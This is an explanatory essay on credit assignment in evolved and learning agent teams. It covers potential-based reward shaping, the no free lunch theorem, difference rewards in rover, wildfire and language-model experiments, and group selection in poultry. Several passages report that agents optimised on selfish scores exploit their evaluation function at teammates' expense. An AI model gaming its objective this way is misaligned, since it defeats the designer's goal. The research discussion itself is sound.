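The potential Φ is the designer's estimate of how promising a situation is, and s and s′ are the situations before and after a step. Take γ = 1, and suppose a cyclist rides from A (potential 0) to B (potential 3) to C (potential 6) and back to A. If the designer rewards progress and ignores retreat, each lap earns 3 + 3 = 6. The formula also subtracts 6 for the return to A, so each lap earns 0.

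Over a whole episode of T steps, the potentials in between cancel, and the added rewards come to

γᵀΦ(final situation) − Φ(first situation)

If the designer sets the potential of every final situation to zero, only the second term remains. That term is the same for every policy that starts in the same place, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, however poor the designer's estimates are. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the original and shaped rewards are unhackable.

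The zero is essential because if the cyclist could end an episode at C and keep its potential, stopping there would earn 6 extra points, more than the 5 for finishing the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added.

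Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only form of added per-step reward that preserves the best policies in every environment. Other forms can be safe under further assumptions. Bahrpeyma reports that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged when several agents learn together, so the poor equilibria in which a team can get stuck also remain.

The cancellation that makes shaping safe also makes it useless to a method that uses only episode totals. *EvIL* (2024) uses a version without discounting, in which shaping leaves every policy's total unchanged. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only original reward is for reaching the goal, every episode that misses it gets the same total, however close the agent came.

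A designer who replaces reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm can therefore keep potential-based shaping without changing the best policy, but the shaping no longer guides the search. It can even do some harm by adding noise to the comparison if candidates start in different places. A cyclist that starts at C loses 6 points from its total, while one that starts at A loses none.

If a search method uses only each agent's total reward, an added reward must change that total to guide the search, for example by giving points for the closest approach to the goal. This can change which agent ranks first. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* deliberately gives up the guarantee that the policy stays the same in order to speed up learning more. A designer who does this has fitted the evaluation to one search method, and should reconsider the added rewards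 before switching to another.

Potential-based shaping is arguably part of the search method. Tabular Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, keeps a table of estimated values for actions. Wiewiora (2003) showed that, with the usual rules for choosing actions, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting this table at the potential Φ. A designer can therefore record the potential among the method's settings and keep the original reward as the evaluation function.

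None of these proofs guarantees faster learning. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the potential made shaping more effective for neural networks, although in theory the constant should make no difference.

### The no free lunch theorem

Agogino and Tumer's expectation that advanced algorithms would do better may seem to conflict with the no free lunch theorem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that, averaged over all possible evaluation functions on a finite set of candidates, any two search methods perform equally well after testing the same number of different candidates.

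For example, if there are four candidates and each scores 0 or 1, there are 16 possible evaluation functions. Suppose a method tests the first candidate and gets 1. Eight functions fit this result, and each untested candidate scores 1 in exactly four of them. The result therefore gives no reason to test one untested candidate before another. Averaged over all possible functions, even a method that moves towards low scores does as well as one that moves towards high scores.

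The theorem rules out a search method that is better for every evaluation function. It still allows one method to be better than another for a particular G, or for the kinds of G that designers write. A later version shows that, if every function in a set is equally likely, all methods tie on average exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling a function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set.

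Few sets have this property. By a formula in Igel's *No Free Lunch Theorems*, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of functions in the small case do. Igel also argues that real problems have structure that shuffling would destroy. One example is that a small change to a candidate rarely turns the best score into the worst. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) argues that many researchers misunderstand these results.

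The theorem concerns only the scores that search methods find, so it has no bearing on whether high-scoring agents serve the designer's goal. Its basic form also assumes a fixed evaluation function, whereas a rover's score for the same behaviour changes as its teammates evolve. Wolpert and Macready prove a second theorem for functions that change over time, but it averages over every possible way the function could change.

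Igel describes a related theorem by Droste, Jansen and Wegener that is a better reason for caution about new methods. With 30 switches there are about a billion candidates. For any function that a method handles well, there are many others that differ from it on at most 1,024 candidates, yet the method has at most one chance in 1,024 of finding the best candidate for any one of them within 1,024 tests. Good performance on a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on a similar evaluation function. Igel notes that invariance does allow strict generalisation. If a method uses only the order of scores, its result on one function also holds for every rescaling that preserves that order.

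## Experiments that change the evaluation function

Theory favours the difference evaluation function D over both the shared team score G and the selfish score P, but it doesn't predict how large the advantage will be or whether it holds when there is noise or missing information. To find out, experimenters keep the search method fixed and change only the score.

### The rover experiments

In 2004, Agogino and Tumer compared the three scores on simulated rovers. Each rover had a population of ten small neural networks, each of which turned eight sensor readings into a movement. In the simplest test, ten rovers faced the same sites in every episode. Rovers selected on P soon learned to drive towards sites, then stopped improving. Rovers selected on G learned slowly but eventually overtook them, and rovers selected on D outperformed both groups by a wide margin.

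In a harder version, a site lost value each time the nearest rover observed it, and G fell further behind. A third test used 30 rovers and placed 30 sites at random in each episode. D again performed best, and P did especially badly, probably because it drew rovers to valuable sites that others were already observing.

The longer journal version varied the team from 5 to 70 rovers and averaged most results over 100 trials. In one set of experiments, Agogino and Tumer never reset the world. Every 15 steps, each site had a 2.5% chance of disappearing, so after 3,000 steps fewer than 1% of the original sites would be left. The rovers had to learn general responses to their sensors, since memorising locations would not have helped for long.

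In that changing world, teams selected on G improved quickly at first and then slowly. Teams selected on P improved at first and then got worse, as rovers became better at raising their own scores at the team's expense. Teams selected on D kept improving well into the run.

The 2004 paper reports that agent-specific scores outperformed G by up to 600%, but doesn't name the baseline. The journal version reports an advantage over G of more than 400% "over random rovers", which means that it compares improvements over rovers that move at random. The percentage can't refer to total scores, because no graph in the journal version covers more than a threefold range of scores. For example, if random rovers score 1,100 points, rovers selected on G score 1,140, and rovers selected on D score 1,300, then D's improvement of 200 points is 400% larger than G's improvement of 40, but its total is only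 14% higher. The 600% figure may also compare improvements rather than totals.

### Why D's lead grew with team size

D's advantage increased as Agogino and Tumer added rovers, which they attribute to the falling learnability of G. As a rough illustration, if each teammate adds independent random variation of size 1 to G, the total variation grows with the square root of the number of teammates, from 2 in a team of 5 to 8.3 in a team of 70. The effect of a rover's own behaviour stays the same. D cancels the variation from teammates at distant sites, so its learnability falls much less.

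P declined for a different reason: more rovers competed for the same sites. With only five rovers in the changing world, P did as well as G because the rovers hardly interacted. The world measured 75 by 75 units in all these experiments, so larger teams were also more crowded. The rover results therefore can't separate the effect of team size from that of crowding.

### Noise and missing information

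Random sensor errors narrowed D's lead but did not remove it, even when the errors were 80% as large as the readings. Teams selected on P did slightly better as the errors grew. Agogino and Tumer suggest that the noise kept these rovers from learning some counterproductive behaviour.

Limited communication affected the scores because each rover had to calculate its score from the teammates it could detect. With a detection radius of 4 units, about 1% of the world, teams selected on D did almost as well as with full information. Teams selected on G did much worse, since a G calculated from partial information is no longer factored. They outperformed teams selected on P only when the radius exceeded 20 units, while teams selected on D performed well until the radius fell to 2.

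Both D and G did worse at a radius of 10 than at some smaller radii. Reducing the radius makes a score less factored but more learnable, and at 10 units the loss in factoredness outweighed the gain in learnability. Giving agents a little more information can therefore make their scores less useful.

### Adding a reference team

Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared D with G in teams of 10 to 100 agents. One task was a version of the rover problem. In the other, agents had to spread out, and G was the average distance from each agent to its nearest teammate. Selecting on D instead of G improved team performance by up to 50%.

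The spreading task shows why the default in D matters. Removing any agent leaves more room for the others, so the average distance goes up. The agents' scores then differ only slightly, which makes selection weak. Colby and Tumer instead replaced the missing agent with a default agent at a fixed distance from its nearest neighbour.

They also tested a score that combines D with the agent's value to a reference team, the best team found so far:

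F = 0.5 · D + 0.5 · (G of the reference team with the agent in it − G of the reference team)

The agent replaces its counterpart in the reference team. Until the search finds a better team, all candidates for that place have the same teammates in this half of the score, which reduces the problem of comparing agents with different partners. With this addition, improvements reached 75%, and the combined score's lead grew with team size in both tasks. Crowding doesn't explain the growth in the spreading task, because the experimenters enlarged the world in proportion to the team. However, they also reduced each agent's population from 200 networks in the smallest teams to 25 in the largest.

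Some of the extra gain may come from more testing. Trying an agent in the reference team takes another simulation, but the published learning curves compare the methods after equal numbers of generations. Results from another variant, which tested each agent in up to ten teams and kept its best result, support this caution. In the spreading task, adding this to D made almost no difference with 10 agents but helped with 100.

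### Fighting simulated wildfires

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, made a similar comparison with reinforcement learning. In the benchmark, called FLARE, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random over a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The burn score measures how long cells burned, up to a cap, averaged over the map. Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each type of reward, using different random seeds, and tested every team on the same 30 new fires. Lower scores are better:

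| Reward used in training | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward, corresponding to G | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward, corresponding to D | 20.9% |
| Individual credit predicted by a learned model | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat the shared reward and the local reward in all eight matched pairs of runs. Its advantage over the shared reward was 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 7.7.

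To calculate the difference reward, the computer replays one step of the fire without the water or firebreak that one agent applied. The replay uses the same random numbers as the original step, so any change in burning comes from that agent. In a test under an earlier version of the rules, using new random numbers for the replay made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. Almost half of the credits were then negative, although firefighting can never increase burning in this simulator.

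The difference reward is calculated by replaying only one step, so it leaves out the later benefit of a firebreak dug well ahead of the flames. In a sample fire, ground crews trained on this reward favoured attacking the flames directly with water, which was free and unlimited for them.

The gain may have depended on a generous rule, so Moghaddasi retrained the teams after requiring ground crews to carry and refill their water and allowing firebreaks to start from burned ground. Teams trained with difference rewards still did better in every matched pair, with a burn score of 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared reward.

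### Predicting credit instead of measuring it

Many systems can't be replayed, so designers often train a model called a critic to predict the team's future reward for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is then an aristocrat utility calculated from these predictions. It equals the predicted reward for the action the agent took minus the average predicted reward for all its possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one.

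In FLARE, teams trained this way did no better than teams trained on the shared reward. Moghaddasi then examined four of the critics by replaying each possible action to the end of the episode. The critics explained more than 90% of the variation in team reward, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. The lower ratios came from 16 replays per action and the higher ones from 64 replays at earlier moments in the fires. Noise inflates the credit measured by replay, so using more replays lowers that measurement and raises the ratio.

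A critic can predict the team's reward accurately and still be wrong about how much each agent contributes to it. Suppose team rewards vary from fire to fire with a standard deviation of 10, and the critic's typical error is 1. The critic then explains 99% of the variance. But if one agent's choice of action typically changes the reward by only 0.1, the critic's error is ten times as large as the effect it needs to detect.

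The exaggeration may not have held these teams back, because the learning algorithm rescales credit before using it. More worryingly, each critic ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, despite their different equipment. Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action for one critic, but even these were too few to establish the correct ranking. Half of the teams trained on predicted credit had also stopped learning because their action scores exceeded a software limit. Removing the limit did not fix the method, which then reached 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for shared-reward teams trained with the same seeds.

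### Scoring the parts of one agent

A designer can also treat the parts of a single agent as a team. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language-model agent that divides money among ten stocks. Its three parts are a planner, a set of tools and a memory. The agent learns which way of retrieving memories works best, and a language model periodically reviews its failures and can propose new retrieval methods.

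The researchers compared three ways of turning the result of each trading period into a learning signal. Uniform credit gives every part the same reward, based on the agent's overall result. A blended method mixes that result with estimates of each part's contribution. Each estimate combines Shapley values (weighted 0.5), the change in the result when a default replaces the part (0.3), and records of what the part did (0.2). In the third method, a language model assigns the credit.

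In the final test, uniform credit gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.13, credit assigned by a language model gave 1.49, and the blended method gave 1.04. The Sharpe ratio is average return divided by its variability, so higher is better. Xu and colleagues tested Shapley and counterfactual credit only in combination, so the result does not show how either would do alone.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. According to an appendix, the researchers found and fixed errors in the credit software. The blended and model-assigned methods then fell to −0.07 and −0.53, which conflicts with the figures in the main comparison. Uniform credit led before and after the fixes, but each method had only five seeds, and the final test covered only 28 trading periods.

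The result is consistent with the rover experiments. In the standard version of this agent, the planner and tools stay fixed while the memory learns, so D has much less variation from teammates to subtract. Estimating each part's contribution can then add more noise than it removes, particularly when the outcome is an hour's movement in stock prices.

### Teams of language models

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, introduced earlier for its use of D, tests teams of two language models. The first writes out its reasoning about a mathematics problem, and the second reads that reasoning and answers the problem. To score the first model, the study compares the team's answer with the answer the second model gives alone. The second model needs a different score because removing it would leave no answer.

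With the same reinforcement-learning algorithm throughout, counterfactual credit raised accuracy on one test, MATH500, for all four base models. Results on a smaller test, AMC23, varied much more:

| Base model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
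| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

A gain of one percentage point on MATH500 is five problems. Counterfactual credit also used more computation, because the second model had to answer additional times on its own. With only two agents, the shared reward contains noise from one teammate, so a small benefit is roughly what the theory predicts.

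*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes larger teams, in which a planner divides a question into subtasks for workers that use tools. The paper calls its method Shapley-based, but each worker's credit is the team's result minus the result with that worker's contribution masked, which is a form of D. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive contributions. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, accuracy was 47.0% without individual credit, 47.6% with credit for only the planner, 48.0% for only the workers, and 50.8% for both. The full method also rewards valid tool calls, so individual credit may not account for the whole improvement.

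Even after this training, only 13% of the calls to workers improved the final result, and 4% made it worse. Masking any of the other 83% did not change the result, so D gave most workers no signal. The method keeps the shared reward in each agent's score, which gives those workers a signal to learn from.

Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, but training requires knowing which of its possible messages is best. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace a single message with alternatives from the same model, rerun the rest of the conversation for each one, and compare the results. This method resembles the aristocrat utility because it compares each message's result with the average result of the others.

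Chen and colleagues used four reruns per message to rank alternative messages in a two-agent team. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29. When Chen and colleagues used their credit estimates for training, the team scored 8.3 percentage points higher on MATH500 than a team trained with MAGRPO, the stronger of the two comparison methods.

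They also derived how noisy the credit should be. If the computer spends B reruns on n alternative messages, and σ² is the variance of the result for a given message, the variance of the credit is

σ² · n² / (B · (n − 1))

With four reruns of each of four messages, the formula gives noise of σ²/3. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and measured noise stayed within 10% of the predicted value for conversations with 2 to 10 decisions. Total computation grows with the number of decisions, because each one needs its own reruns. Eight reruns spread over five decisions would not be enough to test two alternatives for each.

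True Shapley credit has less experimental support here. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) develops a scheme for language-model teams but leaves the experiments to future work.

### What carries over to other evolved agents

The evidence that D helps evolutionary search comes from a few simulated tasks, and Tumer, who helped develop the theory, worked on all of the experiments. The wildfire study is independent, but it tests D with reinforcement learning rather than evolution. Its learning algorithm already subtracts an estimate of the reward expected in each situation, which removes some noise that would remain in an evolutionary method. This could make D more valuable in evolution than in FLARE. On the other hand, FLARE's learner receives credit at every step, whereas an evolutionary method adds the steps into a total that doesn't show which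 action earned what. D will probably outperform G in large evolved teams whose members work mostly on separate things, but these studies don't provide a reliable estimate of the gain.

Whether a designer can calculate D depends on the task. For the rovers, the calculation requires only the positions of nearby teammates. For FLARE, it requires a simulator that can restore an earlier moment exactly, which nobody can do with a real fire. Teams that communicate only in text are easier to replay outside a simulator, as long as the record includes everything that affects what happens next. But restoring the text doesn't undo an email that an agent has sent or a change it has made to a live database.

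All of these experiments treat G as a correct statement of the goal. That is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers, but less so for the burn score, which gives every cell of the map equal weight. A crew that saves ten cells of scrub scores higher than one that saves a village on a single cell.

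## Breeding experiments: selecting individuals or groups

Poultry breeders, like designers of agent teams, must choose between a selfish score and a global one. They can rank individual hens by the eggs each one lays, or rank whole cages by their output. Breeding experiments compare the two scores in living animals.

### Muir's caged hens

Hens that share a cage peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982, William Muir began breeding White Leghorn hens for life in shared cages. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, explains that he caged the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected each family as a group. The results changed quickly:

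| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 days of life | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the original laying rate, 348 days would yield about 181 eggs, so longer survival accounts for roughly 90 of the 146 additional eggs and faster laying for the rest. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation.

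Muir also kept an unselected line, whose mortality in generation 6 was 9.1%. But those hens lived in single cages, so their death rate doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared together. Better feed or management over the years could explain part of the fall in deaths.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages: behavioral responses* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compared hens bred by group selection for seven generations with unselected hens and a commercial strain. All the hens had intact beaks and were kept in 12-hen cages. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007), 20% of the group-selected hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the commercial strain.

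The gap between 20% and 54% is good evidence that group selection worked. The commercial strain's 89% is weaker evidence against individual selection, because that strain also had different ancestors. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) states that individual selection from the same starting population made survival worse. However, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014), a review that Muir co-wrote, mentions only the group-selected, unselected and commercial lines. Experiments with quail give a cleaner comparison.

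### Why the best layer can be a bad cage mate

A hen can lay more eggs because her body produces them efficiently or because she drives other hens away from the food. Her own egg count doesn't distinguish between the two.

In an invented example, nine hens share a cage, and an average hen lays 200 eggs. An aggressive hen lays 10 more than average but causes each of her eight cage mates to lay 2 fewer. A peaceful hen lays 4 more and has no effect on the others. If both live in a cage with seven average hens, the aggressive hen lays 210 eggs and the peaceful one 202. A breeder who ranks individuals will choose the aggressive hen.

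Her daughters then share cages with other aggressive hens. When all nine are aggressive, each lays 200 + 10 − 16 = 194 eggs, fewer than before selection began. Nine peaceful hens would lay 204 each.

The theory of social genetic effects, which Ellen and colleagues trace to work by Griffing in 1967, describes this with two inherited quantities. An animal's direct effect d changes its own result, and its social effect s changes the result of each group mate. In a group of n animals, animal i's result is

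yᵢ = μ + dᵢ + (sum of the other animals' s) + non-inherited effects

where μ is the average. Each animal's social effect counts once for every group mate, so its total breeding value is

TBVᵢ = dᵢ + (n − 1) · sᵢ

The aggressive hen's total breeding value is 10 + 8 × (−2) = −6, and the peaceful hen's is 4.

A hen's total breeding value is the inherited part of the difference evaluation function D, with an average animal as the default. If a breeder replaced the hen with an average one, whose d and s are both zero, the cage's expected output would change by exactly the original hen's total breeding value.

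The breeders' model is simpler than the rover problem because it adds up fixed effects. In this model, a hen's contribution is the same whoever her cage mates are, whereas a rover's contribution depends on where the other rovers go. But breeders can't calculate D by replaying a year without one hen, so they have to estimate d and s statistically from many related animals in many cages.

### When individual selection backfires

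When group mates are unrelated, a hen's own result reflects her direct effect but not her social effect, which appears only in the results of others. Selection on individual results therefore improves the population only if

Var(d) + (n − 1) · Cov(d, s) > 0

If animals that do well themselves tend to harm others, the covariance is negative. If it is negative enough, each round of selection makes the population worse.

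Ellen and colleagues used genetic estimates from hens that cannibalise each other to predict how many days of survival one generation of selection would add:

| Stock and method | Unrelated cage mates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purebred, best individuals | +9.7 | +12.6 | +15.5 |
| Purebred, best groups | +9.6 | +16.1 | +22.1 |
| Crossbred, best individuals | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
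| Crossbred, best groups | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

Individual selection works in the purebred hens because the longer-lived hens did not survive at their cage mates' expense. Among the crossbred hens, the longer-lived ones did survive at their cage mates' expense, so selecting the longest-lived individuals would shorten the average life.

Housing sisters together helps whether breeders select individuals or groups. Sisters share many genes, so a hen who inherits a tendency to peck probably lives with others who have it too, which makes her less likely to survive. Her individual result therefore partly reflects how her genes affect others.

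### Wade's beetles

In the 1970s, Michael Wade imposed selection on groups of flour beetles. He bred from the largest groups in some lines and the smallest in others. After nine rounds, groups averaged 178 beetles in the lines selected for large groups and 20 in the lines selected for small ones, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Ellen and colleagues report that selecting individuals for larger group size made groups smaller in the next generation.

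Beetles in the lines Wade selected for small groups also came to eat more of one another's eggs and young. Small groups could have evolved through restraint, with each beetle laying fewer eggs. Group selection produced the small groups Wade selected for, but through behavior that a designer who wanted peaceful small groups would reject. A factored score has the same limitation when the global evaluation function G omits something the designer wants.

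Group selection may be weak in nature even though it worked for Wade. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, another essay by Yudkowsky, describes a simulation in which altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3%, but groups of pure altruists did twice as well as selfish groups. Altruists persisted in groups of 25 but disappeared in groups of 50. A breeder avoids this obstacle by deciding directly which groups reproduce, and a designer of evolutionary search can do the same.

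In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues found 280 studies that support selection at more than one level. They counted a study as support if it explicitly measured those levels, even if individual selection was stronger, so the total doesn't show how often group selection was stronger.

### Quail and the choice of cage mates

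Muir and colleagues tested the theory on Japanese quail, which they bred for body weight at 43 days in cages of 16. The birds got one limited meal a day. By the team's estimates, Var(d) was 24.6, Cov(d, s) was −1.2 and Var(s) was 1.04. For individual selection among unrelated birds, the condition above gives

24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6

The variance of the total breeding value is much larger:

24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6

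Each quail has little effect on any one cage mate, but those effects add up across all fifteen. Most of the inherited variation that could improve the cage as a whole therefore lies in social effects, and individual selection makes almost no use of that variation.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which selection on estimated total breeding value raised weight by 0.52 grams per hatch. Selection on direct effects alone produced no gain and increased deaths.

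In the 2013 experiment, Muir and colleagues selected two lines of birds for weight, using the same statistical model and selection intensity. The only difference was that one line lived in family groups and the other in groups of unrelated birds. A bird that died before weighing counted as zero grams, so the score penalised deadly aggression as well as slow growth. The family line gained 1.30 grams per three-week breeding cycle and the other line 0.13, close to the theory's predictions of 1.8 and 0.1. In the later cycles, mortality was 6.6% in the family line and 8.5% in the other.

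Simply caging relatives together thus did better than estimating direct and social effects separately. Muir and colleagues point out that these estimates can be unreliable.

Group selection also increases inbreeding, because keeping or rejecting whole families leaves fewer families to breed from. This uses up variation that later generations may need. Muir and colleagues calculate that when cage mates are at least half-siblings, giving group performance only 20% of the weight achieves nearly the full gain from group selection, with less inbreeding.

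### Results on commercial farms

The benefits have been smaller in ordinary commercial breeding. Ellen and colleagues describe a company that selected hens for six generations based on how long their caged relatives survived. In the three generations where the lines were compared, the line bred for long survival outlived the line bred for short survival by 26 to 29 days. Its advantage over an unselected control was 13, −12 and 19 days. Selection was weak because the company had to choose parents before it knew how long most of their relatives would live.

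Nielsen, Horndrup and colleagues (2023), in *Selection for social genetic effects in purebred pigs improves behaviour and handling*, compared 274 pens of pigs whose parents had high or low social breeding values for growth, which estimate an animal's genetic effect on its pen mates' growth. Each additional unit of social breeding value was associated with 0.06 fewer ear injuries per pig, compared with an average of 0.98. The high and low groups differed by 1.6 units, so the expected reduction is about 10%. Pigs with high values were also calmer during weighing, but tail biting did not change. Nobody had selected for behaviour directly, so selecting for pen mates' growth seems to have made the pigs gentler.

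Social effects are widespread. The meta-analysis *Indirect genetic effects increase the heritable variation available to selection* (2024) found that including them raised the heritable share of variation by an average of 66%, to 0.45. The effects were most prominent in behaviour. But social effects don't always set individuals against the group. Ellen and colleagues report that mink that bite more also get bitten more, so selecting mink with few bite marks should reduce biting.

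Breeders may soon rely less on indirect estimates. Osorio-Gallardo, van Putten and colleagues (2026, *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour*) tracked individually marked hens with cameras to study the genetics of piling, in which birds crowd together and can smother each other.

### Yudkowsky's warning

Yudkowsky's essay uses Muir's hens to argue that the results of an evolutionary process depend on exactly how it is set up. Breeders who chose the best individual layers got more eggs, but also hens that needed trimmed beaks or separate cages. The essay compares this to the energy company Enron, which fired the lowest-rated 10% of its employees each year and so rewarded traders who cheated or undermined colleagues. As one commenter replied, bad incentives explain Enron's troubles without evolutionary theory.

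Another commenter wrote that artificial evolution produces exactly what the fitness function rewards, even if the function's author doesn't understand what that is. Someone disagreed, replying that the breeders wanted eggs but got fewer by selecting individuals than they could have by applying the same measure to groups ("fitness=eggs, vehicle=group").

The reply identifies a choice that a designer can overlook. After deciding what to measure, the designer must still decide whether an agent is selected to reproduce on its own measurement or its group's. Muir's hen experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this choice, because he selected for survival as well as egg production. The quail experiment comes closer, because the measure stayed the same and only the grouping changed.

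A third commenter objected that Muir chose unusually crowded conditions and that yields keep rising even though most breeders ignore group effects. The essay notes that American milk output per cow doubled between 1905 and 1965 and then doubled again. Rising yields show that social effects have not cancelled the gains, but not how much larger the gains could have been. *Towards assessing indirect genetic effects in dairy cattle* says the size of these effects in dairy cattle is still unknown.

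The essay also stresses that a few generations of selection can achieve little compared with billions of years of evolution. That may be true of complex new organs, but Muir's hens changed greatly within three generations because the necessary variation already existed. The essay's low estimate of what evolutionary algorithms can design is out of date, as systems such as AlphaEvolve have since shown.

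### What animals cannot show about software

Muir's hens already had competitive instincts when his experiment began. A randomly initialised neural network has none, so ways of harming teammates must first evolve, and breeding experiments can't show how long that takes. Six or seven generations are also too few to reveal exploits that need hundreds to develop.

Muir's experiment also differs from Agogino and Tumer's method in population structure. All the hens came from one breeding line, so selecting an aggressive hen would fill later cages with her aggressive descendants. Agogino and Tumer's method uses a separate population for each agent, so a controller that harms its teammates can take over one place in the team but can't spread to the others.

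Unlike breeders, designers can also replay a test without one agent, or fill a whole team with copies of a single controller. In the breeders' model, each member of a team of identical copies has an expected result of μ + d + (n − 1) · s, so ranking controllers by one copy's own score is the same as ranking them by total breeding value. But one controller must then handle every role.

*The Selfish Machine* argues that people plan the selection of AI systems, so even a ruthlessly competitive market need not favour selfish systems. Laying hens are a reason for caution, because breeders planned their selection too and still got birds that killed their cage mates.

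Breeders can choose which animals reproduce, but they can't replace sexual reproduction with an evolution strategy or reinforcement learning, so their experiments provide no evidence on whether an evaluation function keeps working when the search method changes.

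## Experiments that change the search method

Unlike a hen breeder, a software designer can replace the search method without changing the evaluation function. Agogino and Tumer's claim of modularity could mean that the new method can use the same scores, that it reaches scores as high as before, or that the agents it finds still serve the designer's goal. Most experiments measure only the scores agents reach. Fewer check whether agents exploit the evaluation function, and most of those study language models or small simulated worlds.

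### Simulated annealing with learning agents

At about the time of the rover experiments, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari added the same kind of individual scores to simulated annealing in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. Simulated annealing keeps one candidate and proposes random changes to it. It accepts every improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck. In the new version, called intelligent coordinates, each variable of the candidate was an agent that learned from past scores which values to propose.

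One test was to pack 20 items into as few bins as possible, with a separate agent choosing the bin for each item. The researchers ran the learning agents with and without the annealing step, and scored them by either the global evaluation function G or the difference evaluation function D. The table gives the average number of bins after 200 steps, so lower is better:

| Search method | Agents scored by G | Agents scored by D |
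|---|---|---|
| Learning agents alone | 7.84 | 3.52 |
| Learning agents with annealing | 7.84 | 3.32 |

Ordinary annealing, without learning agents, used 6.00 bins. Adding the annealing step to the learning agents reduced the number of bins by at most 0.2, about the margin of error, while replacing G with D more than halved it. D also outperformed G in Moghaddasi's wildfire teams, which used reinforcement learning, so D has outperformed G under three quite different kinds of search.

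The bin-packing experiment is a mild test because both versions contain the same learning agents. Wolpert and colleagues had also adapted the evaluation for search before they compared any methods. They gave every method a modified bin count that penalises half-full bins, because the plain count is hard to search on.

### Evolving programs versus repeated sampling

Systems that evolve programs with language models have many parts, such as several subpopulations, an archive of past programs and rules for choosing parents. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether these parts improve the results. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods:

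- Random sampling asks the language model for about 2,000 separate programs and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then for 20 more, each time showing the model three random programs from the previous round that ran without errors. After ten rounds it starts afresh.

Neither method chooses parents by their scores. Every method got $20 per problem, the same plain prompts and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. The nine problems came from the AlphaEvolve paper, and in each one a program has to construct a mathematical object that a computer can check. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them and sequential sampling on six, including two ties in each case. These are five of the nine:

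| Problem | Better result | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn problem: smallest triangle formed by 11 points | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
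| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, and another run could have changed several of these results. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the methods perform similarly than that sampling is better. In ten machine-learning competitions, blind sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, only twice, while sequential sampling did so six times.

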